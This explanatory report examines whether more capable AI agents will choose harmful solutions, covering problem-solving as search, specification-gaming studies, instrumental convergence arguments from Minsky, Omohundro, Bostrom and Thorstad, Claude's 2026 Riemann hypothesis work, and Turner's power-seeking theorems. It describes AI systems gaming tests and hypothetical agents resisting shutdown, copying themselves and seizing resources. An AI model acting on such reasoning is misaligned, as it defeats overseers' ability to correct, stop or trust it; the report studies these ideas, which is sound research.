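# Intelligence as problem-solving, and whether capable agents should be expected to solve problems in harmful ways

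## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

When someone gives a very capable agent a task without saying how to do it, the agent has to choose the method. Suppose a hospital manager asks an assistant, human or machine, to cut the electricity bill by a fifth before the end of the year. The assistant could replace old lamps or negotiate a cheaper tariff, but it could also switch off a ward's ventilation at night or tamper with the meter. The manager didn't think to forbid the last two because no sensible employee would do them. Both are harmful solutions, meaning that they achieve the task, or the score used to measure it, by hurting people or breaking limits the task-giver wanted kept.

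Researchers in AI safety disagree about what to expect as AI systems become more capable. Some define intelligence as the ability to find whatever solves a problem, and infer that a more intelligent agent will also find more harmful solutions, so high capability is dangerous by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold a strong form of this view. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it.

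Others reply that capability determines only which solutions an agent can find, while its goals, training and situation determine which it chooses. The wording of the International AI Safety Report 2026 leans towards this view. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report as finding that loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems are misaligned, which the report explains as having goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. The report also found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, with some calling it implausible.

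### Problem-solving as search

The idea that intelligence is a kind of search is nearly as old as the field of AI. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created the General Problem Solver, a program they hoped would work on any problem a user could state formally. Newell and Simon (1958) gave an early account of it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The user specified the objects, the operations that could change them, and the goal, and the program then applied a strategy called means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If something blocked that operation, the program made removing the obstacle a subgoal and applied the same strategy to it.

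The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the program could solve, illustrates the method. Three disks of different sizes are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, and the player must move them to the rightmost peg one at a time without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk is on the wrong peg but cannot move while the two smaller disks are on top of it, so the solver sets a subgoal of moving those two to the middle peg. The middle-sized disk cannot move there while the smallest is on top of it, so the solver sets a further subgoal of moving the smallest disk to the rightmost peg. That move is legal immediately, and six more finish the puzzle.

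The solver works out the step "put the smallest disk on the right-hand peg" itself, since the task doesn't specify it. The step is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Newell and Simon later reduced problem-solving to a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a test, which identifies a good one. In the hospital, the test is the figure on the bill, and the generator is whatever the assistant can think of. The General Problem Solver could not cheat at the Tower of Hanoi, because its list of operations held only legal moves. It was also weak, because the number of possible sequences of moves grows so fast with their length that its search failed on anything outside small formal problems. An agent with a computer and a company account has no such list of permitted operations,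 and if it is capable, its search is less likely to fail.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

A more general definition came half a century later. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and took their common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this idea mathematically, with an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and gets a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

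The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

In the formula, the universal intelligence of agent pi is a weighted sum of the values that pi achieves in every environment mu in the set E. The weight for each environment is two to the power of minus K of mu.

- Υ (capital upsilon) is the result, a single number for how intelligent the agent is.
- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each action.
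- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

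The measure strongly favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high V in the environment of chess and almost none anywhere else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. The measure is an ideal rather than a usable test, because no computer can calculate K exactly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in making decisions, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

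The argument about harm depends on V, which adds up only reward, rather than on the weights. The formula has no separate term for the agent's goal, which is set by whatever produces reward in the environment. If the reward in the hospital is the number of kilowatt-hours saved, an agent that finds the ventilation switch does at least as well as one that overlooks it. If the reward also drops whenever a patient suffers, the same formula ranks the agent that keeps the air running higher. Legg and Hutter's definition is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute, because it ties intelligence to success without specifying what counts as success.

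### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. More precisely, a capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances when it could do otherwise. For example, a hospital engineer knows how to shut off the air to a ward but may never do it. An agent's final goals shape its propensities, but so do habits from training and the pressures of its situation, so two agents with the same final goal can behave differently.

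Capability and propensity also affect success differently as they increase. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance of success at a task as always rising with capability. With a propensity, they model it as rising and then falling, since too little or too much of a tendency can spoil the result. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless agent goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, but neither mistake comes from being bad at arithmetic.

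To test the model, Romero and colleagues used prompts to push language models from six families towards more or less of four tendencies, including aversion to risk and a readiness to answer questions without knowing the answer. Capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. None of the four is a tendency to do harm, so the result doesn't measure danger. It does support measuring what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. The test battery that the researchers released covers 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. The EU's code of practice for AI makes a similar distinction. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to examine a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as sources of risk,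 as well as its capabilities.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the case for danger by default comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Solving a problem means searching for options that score well.
2. Some harmful options score well.
3. Better solvers find more of those options.
4. The score does not fully count the harm.
5. So better solvers will more often choose harm.

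The complaint about definitions applies to **Premise 1**. Yudkowsky and Soares analyse intelligence as prediction, which is working out what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about a particular result. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, points out that prediction can be scored precisely, by the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the truth, and that developers train AI systems on this score. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in Reason magazine, objects that including steering in the definition builds the conclusion into the premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but cannot clear it. On this account, steering also requires feedback, memory, some means of acting, and persistent goals.

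The objection works against any argument that rests on the word "intelligence" alone, but it has less force against the systems people now build. A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself. The loop and the tools give it feedback, a memory and the means to act, and anyone who gives it a task also gives it at least a temporary goal. Premise 1 is therefore a fair description of language agents, though not of everything that deserves to be called intelligent.

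**Premise 2** is easy to accept too quickly, because a harmful option that beats doing nothing may still serve the agent's goal less well than a harmless one. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a person who could fly to San Francisco for $20,000 or for $400. Either ticket would get them there, but nobody should predict that they will buy the $20,000 one. Similarly, shutting off a ward's ventilation saves electricity, but if a new heat pump saves more, an agent that wants the lowest bill and has to pick one of the two will buy the heat pump. The entry argues that this objection does not apply to very general strategies such as acquiring resources, because it is hard to think of a better alternative that does without them.

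The objection to **premise 3** is that better solvers also find more of the good options. There is relevant evidence from reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means earning the reward or passing the check without doing the task as intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which makes behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely, raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Models also gamed the task more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the effect varied among the eight test environments. Premise 3 predicts this pattern. But Claude models had the lowest rates in the study even though they are capable, so something besides ability affected the rates.

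*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It lets coding agents see one set of tests and hides a second set, which covers uses that the specification already implies. It measures hacking by how much an agent's score drops from the visible tests to the hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker models' scores dropped much more on the hidden ones, and even the strongest models' scores dropped somewhat. Part of the drop may be due to incompetence, since code can be brittle even when the agent didn't choose a shortcut. Still, a more capable agent has less need for shortcuts because it can write code that meets the specification.

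Task difficulty seems to matter for the same reason. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted a hidden solution and an exploitable bug in three puzzles, one of them the Tower of Hanoi, and tested five models at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose as the puzzle got harder. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so the individual figures are rough, but the trend makes sense because adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi lengthens the honest solution without making the hidden one harder to reach.

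The argument depends most on **Premise 4**, and most of those who reject the conclusion reject this premise. An agent that cares about the harm will count it. Arbital generally defends the idea that very different goals lead to similar strategies, but it accepts that a person who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most other possible goals. Developers can also train a model to avoid certain acts, or limit what it can do. Defenders of the premise can point to the word "fully", because a very thorough searcher needs only one omission from its target to find a harmful solution. The hospital manager, for example, could add patients' comfort to the target and still leave out the night nurses, the vaccine fridges and the accuracy of the meter.

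The numbered list also depends on an unstated assumption that the agent takes the option with the highest score. The pure form of such an agent is an expected utility maximiser, which gives each outcome a number and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Many people, and perhaps many machines, instead stop at the first plan that is good enough.

### Five plans or five hundred

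A small calculation shows how much the claim depends on premise 4. Suppose one in 100 plans for cutting the bill is harmful. Every harmful plan scores 120, while the other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A planner considers some plans chosen at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

Harmful plans outscore all others, so the planner chooses one whenever it finds one. Each random plan has a 0.99 chance of being harmless. The chance that five plans are all harmless is 0.99^5, or 0.951, which leaves a 4.9% chance of finding a harmful one. For 500 plans, the chance that all are harmless falls to 0.0066, so the planner finds a harmful one 99.3% of the time. The two planners have the same goal and differ only in how many plans they consider.

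Now let the score subtract something for harm, and let the planner leave the building as it is for a score of 0.

| Points subtracted for harm | Score of a harmful plan | Planner that examines 5 plans chooses harm | Planner that examines 500 plans chooses harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 110 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 30 | 90 | 3.2% | practically never |
| 130 | −10 | never | never |

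When harmful plans lose 130 points, doing nothing scores higher than any of them, and neither planner chooses one. The stronger planner still finds harmful plans 99.3% of the time, so its capability is intact even though its propensity to choose them is zero. People who expect danger by default think real scores resemble those at the top of the table, while their opponents think training and good design can bring an agent to the bottom row.

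The rows in between are less obvious. Subtracting 10 points leads to the same choices as ignoring harm, because a harmful plan at 110 still beats everything else. Subtracting 30 makes the stronger planner the safer one. Its 500 plans will almost certainly include an ordinary one that scores above 90, whereas a planner with only five will sometimes find nothing better than the harmful plan. More search finds more plans of every kind, so its effect on safety depends on which kind ranks highest. The narrowing gap in *SpecBench* may be a case of this, though the example here is far too simple to establish that.

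The figures change again if the planner stops at the first plan that meets the manager's target instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. If every harmful plan meets the target and one ordinary plan in ten does, a planner with time to consider 500 plans ends up with a harmful one about 9.2% of the time instead of 99.3%, even with nothing subtracted for harm. That is still far from safe, but past a certain point, more ability to search no longer increases the risk.

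Two theses associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom bear on which row a real agent would occupy. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. If it is true, an agent's skill at finding plans doesn't guarantee that it counts harm against them when it ranks them. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with most final goals, so many agents will pursue them. If it is true, plans that seize resources or prevent a shutdown will score well on a great many tasks, including tasks that seem unrelated to either.

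## A machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis

One of the older illustrations of instrumental convergence uses a problem in pure mathematics. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which equals zero for some inputs. The positions of these zeros determine where the prime numbers bunch together and thin out. Riemann proposed that every zero that matters for the primes lies on a single vertical line. For 167 years nobody could prove him right or wrong.

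Suppose people ask a very capable machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The machine works out that more computers would improve its chances of finding a proof, so it turns the Earth into computers, and everyone dies. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, citing Russell and Norvig's standard textbook. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, says only that the scenario "possibly originates" with him.

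Taking over the Earth is a harmful solution that scores well because the score measures only the chance of a proof. The machine can find this solution even if nobody gives it a hostile goal and the task doesn't mention the Earth.

### Yudkowsky's two causes

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discusses a larger version in which the machine converts the whole solar system. He thought a system could come to do this in two ways.

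One is a failure of foresight. The AI has a benevolent final goal and is proving the hypothesis only as a favour to someone. Destroying the solar system defeats the purpose of the favour, a mistake he compared to putting your shoes on before your socks. As a remedy, he proposed that the system check how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think much harder about the consequences when the number is large. He also expected such mistakes to become rarer as AI became more intelligent, since a system able to dismantle the solar system could surely work out that the inhabitants would object. He expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.

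The other cause is that developers make the proof the AI's only final goal, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". An AI with that goal lacks the context behind a person's request. People want a proof as one part of their lives, someone has to be there to receive it, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people.

Yudkowsky once argued that intelligence makes this catastrophe less likely, and he now expects superhuman AI to escape human control by default. The two positions are compatible because more intelligence corrects a system's errors about what its actions will lead to, but doesn't give it concerns it lacks. A machine whose only goal was the proof would foresee the deaths and carry on. Developers today also shape a system's goals mostly by training it, so it could end up with a wrong final goal that nobody chose.

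Converting the Earth into computers might not help the machine much. Suppose it searches blindly through strings of symbols from an alphabet of 50. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by 50, so a trillion trillion times more computing lets it search strings only 14 symbols longer. Yudkowsky accepted that the gain from converting the solar system could be extremely small. But if the machine's goal gives no value to what is already there, even a tiny gain makes the conversion worthwhile.

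### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated these drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

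Omohundro starts with self-improvement. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it plays better chess from then on. But a botched change could do lasting damage, particularly if it altered the robot's goals. The robot therefore has a reason to understand its own workings and be clear about its goals before it changes anything.

Being clear about goals means settling how much each one counts. If the robot is also supposed to play checkers, it needs a way to choose between the games. Omohundro expects it to become an expected utility maximiser, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel and time without ending up better off.

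The robot will also protect its goals from change. An agent that loves books would do badly, by its present standards, if an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attackers.

Self-protection is the easiest drive to argue for. A chess-playing robot can't play once it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while some members of his audiences had stood up and screamed at him. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system can protect itself by making copies of itself and spreading them out, so that losing one matters less.

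The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors. Almost any other goal would also be easier to achieve with more energy, matter and time. Since the robot's goal doesn't include the interests of the people who own these things, Omohundro concludes that it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

He doesn't expect simple barriers to help. If the robot would play better chess by changing its own code, and developers block its access to that code, the barrier is one more problem for it to solve. The General Problem Solver treated obstacles the same way, but it could remove them only with legal moves.

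### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He defined it as the claim that certain instrumental values help achieve many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Arbital makes the same point about airline passengers, who all bought tickets without necessarily enjoying it. Seeking resources likewise comes from ordinary planning, so a developer can't make a system safe by finding and deleting its desire for resources, which may not exist.

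Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. The table applies each one to the machine working on the Riemann hypothesis and gives some of the conditions under which Bostrom thinks an agent has less reason to pursue that goal.

| Instrumental goal | How it would help with the proof | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The machine can't finish the proof if someone has shut it down | An exact copy could carry on the work |
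| Keeping its final goals | A machine that comes to prefer chess will drop the proof | Changing a goal would win the trust of others, or storing the goal costs too much |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | It finds good ideas sooner | A reliable expert is available, or learning costs more than it brings |
| Better technology | Faster chips and algorithms test more ideas | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
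| More resources | More computers can run more searches | Resources are expensive, or rivals already hold them |

The exceptions matter. For the third row, Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also disagrees with Omohundro about consistency. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never bets, it has little reason to spend effort fixing those beliefs.

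His most alarming conclusion, that an agent would try to acquire resources without limit, applies to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy, such as spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Agents without such technology, Bostrom writes, may often find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile. The same agent could therefore be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. He imagines a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as that serves its goal. It would stop cooperating as soon as it expected that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits.

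### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the word "implying" in Bostrom's definition hides the hardest part of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
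- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some degree, far fewer would harm others badly to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The evidence that money is useful is the same in every case, so we can't predict from its usefulness alone how far someone will go.

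A machine that only asks its developers for another rack of servers would satisfy Goal Pursuit. Minsky's scenario requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which follows only because the story gives the machine a single goal. Thorstad's bank example shows that the inference from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fails for agents who care about several things. The example can't show that AI systems will be such agents, and people who expect danger by default reply that developers may well deploy misaligned systems.

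Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but thinks the argument needs a great deal of it. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to some other achievable goal that it outweighed everything else. He finds no known training failure that comes close to this.

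That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats instrumental convergence as sufficient on its own. It is weaker as reassurance, because every known case involves systems far less powerful than the ones in dispute. Arbital concedes part of Thorstad's point by describing instrumental convergence as a claim about most possible agent designs, not a forecast of what any particular laboratory will build. Other researchers have tried to close the gap by proving theorems about power.

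### Would a limited goal be enough?

Yudkowsky called proving the Riemann hypothesis a once-off goal, meaning one that no later event can undo. He pointed out that the usual argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that needs continual attention. A chess robot, for example, can always play another game. Once a once-off goal is complete, survival has no further value to the system. He guessed that such a system would probably become inactive, get stuck on some leftover subgoal, or start acting at random.

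This suggests giving AI systems only goals that they can finish. Bostrom responds in a footnote about an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it runs a test. Each further test would make it slightly more certain. If testing has no downside and the agent has no better use for its time, it keeps testing forever and acquires more resources to do it with.

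The same could happen with a proof. Suppose the machine puts the chance of a hidden mistake at 1%, and each round of checking catches nine mistakes out of ten. The first round raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If each round also carried a penalty equivalent to 0.01 percentage points, the machine would stop after two.

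So the limit has to cover effort as well as the result. Arbital describes an agent that would take only the resources it needed, because its goals could be met in a bounded region of space and time with bounded effort, and because it would count its impact on the world against any plan. According to the entry, developers would have to build these properties in deliberately, and an agent in which they failed would go back to acquiring more resources. The choice of penalty also matters, because charging the machine for electricity would protect nobody if it found a way to get electricity free.

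Even with a finite goal, every additional computer makes success a little more likely until the machine finds a proof, so the instruction "prove the Riemann hypothesis" still raises Minsky's problem. Changing the instruction to "work on it for two days on these servers and report what you find" removes much of the problem, provided the system treats the limits as part of the task.

### Subgoals that people want AI to have

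Most instrumental goals look less sinister outside thought experiments about a machine that consumes the planet. Learning, checking one's work and saving time are useful for most purposes. tailcalled (2022) argues in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* that general ability consists of being good at such things.

The argument begins with the no-free-lunch theorems, under which every problem-solving method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable tasks. Correct arithmetic earns marks on a normal test but would lose them on a test that penalized every correct sum, and across all imaginable tests the gains and losses cancel out. Real tasks are not spread out so evenly. They share many subtasks, so an agent that handles the common ones well will do well at many other tasks. There would be no general intelligence if every goal needed its own special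 method.

On this account, people want AI systems to pursue widely useful subgoals, including some forms of power. An AI that can earn money by itself, for example, is more useful than one that can't. But tailcalled argues that developers lack a way to direct that power towards what people want.

Erik Jenner, commenting on the post, agreed that ambitious tasks need some power but objected that this doesn't justify unlimited amounts. An AI developing nanotechnology needs laboratories and computing. Killing everyone who might interfere would raise its chance of success a little, but nobody needs that extra chance, and people would much prefer a system that lets them shut it down. tailcalled replied that the amount of power might be the wrong thing to limit, because an AI could build up large resources and still refuse to use them against the people it answers to. Both comments are compatible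 with Thorstad's distinction, and neither gives a reason to think a useful AI must go to extremes.

Cooperation might also be a widely useful subgoal. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would have to become ethical, because trade and collaboration help with most goals. They reply that an agent would trade only while trade served its goals better than taking what it wanted by force. That is correct for an agent with no other reason to behave well, and it makes the balance of power between people and the machine very important.

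### What happened in August 2026

In 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of the company's AI model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this first attempt.

Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each took on part of the work. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Together they ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens, which are the words and parts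 of words a language model writes.

They improved a related result but didn't prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining several existing lines of research. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the contribution was interesting but that the approach wouldn't lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Even 100% wouldn't have proved it, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share could still lie elsewhere.

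Claude pursued mild forms of several of Bostrom's instrumental goals during this work. It gathered information by downloading 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result, and it added reasoning capacity by running subagents. Anthropic describes no attempt to obtain computing or access that Claude hadn't been given. Anthropic sells the model, but its account describes in detail what the subagents did.

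The checking also ended. Subagents searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch, and then Claude recommended that a human number theorist examine it. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined it, while Claude and another staff member produced a version of the proof that a computer can verify. If anything, Sumner had the opposite of Minsky's problem, since Claude began by doubting that it could make progress and Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

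### The proof in November

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. This time an expert guided the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge first directed the search in an easier area of the mathematics, then moved it to another that might let him combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis.

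Blind search could never have found a proof of that length, even with the whole Earth as a computer. Alpöge and Claude needed ideas that narrowed the search, and better ideas are an alternative to more hardware. Turning the planet into computers is like buying the $20,000 fare in the plane-ticket example.

Less is public about the resources used for the November proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, but gives no figure for the computing used and mentions no attempt by Claude to obtain more. This is weak evidence that Claude made no such attempt, because an unauthorised one would be more likely to appear in Anthropic's own logs than in a news story published on the day of the announcement.

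In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to company figures that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents needed about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,200 times what Claude used in August. Minsky was right that hard mathematics can require a lot of computing, but in this case the company launched the agents and supplied the machines.

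The 2026 work therefore counts against the idea that a hard enough problem will by itself drive a capable solver to seize resources. The problem was clearly hard. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult kind of thinking.

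But in addition to a hard problem, Minsky's machine had the proof as its only goal and the power to take over a planet. Claude had learned many other habits in training, including a readiness to hand its work to a person for checking, and it had no easy way to acquire the world's computers. Thorstad would expect a system with those habits to behave well. Bostrom would expect even a system without them to behave well, as long as the drawbacks of seizing hardware outweighed the benefits. The Riemann work can't distinguish between these explanations, because it never tested an agent that had both an unbounded goal and the means to take what it wanted.

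Yudkowsky didn't find the result reassuring. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that could enrich it further. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. If he is right, the training that produced a well-behaved mathematician could also help produce systems with far more power to seize resources, and nobody has tested what their goals would be with that much power.

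## A small decision problem in which most goals favour keeping options open

The instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about most possible goals, so one agent's good behaviour on one task can't show whether it is true. Testing it directly requires counting goals, which is possible only in a world small enough to write down completely.

An agent has two buttons. "Stop" shuts it down and leads to outcome S. "Continue" keeps it running and lets it bring about whichever of outcomes A, B and C it likes best. The agent's goal is a list of four numbers, one for the value it places on each outcome. If we pick these numbers at random, independently and from the same continuous range, such as 0 to 1, ties practically never happen and each outcome is the agent's favourite a quarter of the time. The agent presses Stop only if S is its favourite, so it continues under three quarters of goals.

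If n outcomes stay open instead of three, continuing is best for n out of every n + 1 goals, which is 91% when n is ten and 99.9% when n is a thousand. Stopping leads to only one outcome, which is rarely the best of many, so an agent can favour continuing without fearing death.

The result depends on the agent being free to choose later. If it had to commit to outcome A before pressing Continue, it would compare A with S, and each would be better for half of all goals. The result also depends on the values of the outcomes varying independently. If A, B and C were always equally good, the agent would in effect be choosing between two outcomes, and continuing would be best for only half of all goals.

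### Swapping values between outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) proves a much more general version. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total discounted reward.

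In this report, power means an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including by controlling resources or people. Turner and colleagues give the idea a number:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

In words, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

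- s is the state the agent is in.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.
- R is a reward function, which plays the part of a goal, and D gives the probability of each one.
- V* is the most reward that an agent with goal R can expect to collect from state s onwards.
- R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it.
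- E takes the average over all the goals in D.
- The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

In the two-button world, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent has a power of 1/2 after stopping, the average of one random number, and 3/4 after continuing, the average of the highest of three.

One objection to drawing values at random is that nobody knows which distribution to use. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one by starting from any goal and considering every goal that results from reshuffling its values among the states. Suppose the agent values S at 10 and A, B and C at 5, 3 and 0. Those four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of them S gets the 10, so the agent stops, and in the other 18 it continues. Swapping the value of S with that of A, B or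 C turns each goal that favours stopping into three different goals that favour continuing. The same is true of any four different numbers.

In larger worlds, the theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another. At least as many of the reshuffled goals then favour the action with more options as favour the other. Some of the results also require the agent to be patient. With a discount rate of 0, it looks only one step ahead, and when rewards are random, one neighbouring state is as likely to be better as another.

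The video game Pac-Man shows how this applies to shutdown. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost, the game ends in a single final state, whereas avoiding the ghost keeps thousands of other states within reach. For most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward over an unlimited future avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents following such policies would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

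Power-seeking in this sense can be harmless. For a robot in a room with a vase, most goals favour not smashing the vase immediately, because a smashed vase leaves fewer possibilities. Power-seeking can also waste time. In one of the paper's examples, one road leads to three final outcomes and another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only one goal in three, because an agent that prefers either of the two shared outcomes gets there sooner by the direct road.

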